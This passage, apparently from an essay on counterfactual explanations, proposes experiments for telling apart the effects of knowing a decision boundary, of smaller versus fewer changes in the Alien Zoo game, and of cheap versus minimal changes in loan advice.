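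The nearer alternative is fully informative only if people know that it is the nearest, because someone who reads just that 4 units would have been all right can't tell whether 5 would have been too. A third group should therefore also learn that 4 was the most John could have drunk. A fourth should get the same facts in a causal sentence, that John was over the limit because he drank 6 units and could have drunk at most 4. If the third and fourth groups did equally well, and better than the first, the benefit would come from knowing where the boundary is rather than from the word "if".

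Alien Zoo comes closest to such a test because both groups read the same kind of sentence. But the more distant meals may also have changed more plants, so it isn't clear whether players benefited from smaller changes or fewer changes. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing suggestions that change one plant by one leaf, one plant by four leaves, and four plants by one leaf each.

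Testing advice requires a different measure, because an applicant can get the loan without being able to predict what the bank would decide about anyone else. Leaves are free in Alien Zoo, but an applicant has to find $5,000 or persuade an employer to raise their pay. A version of the game could charge players different prices for leaves. The closest meal would then sometimes be too expensive, and researchers could see whether players did better with the smallest change or the cheapest one.
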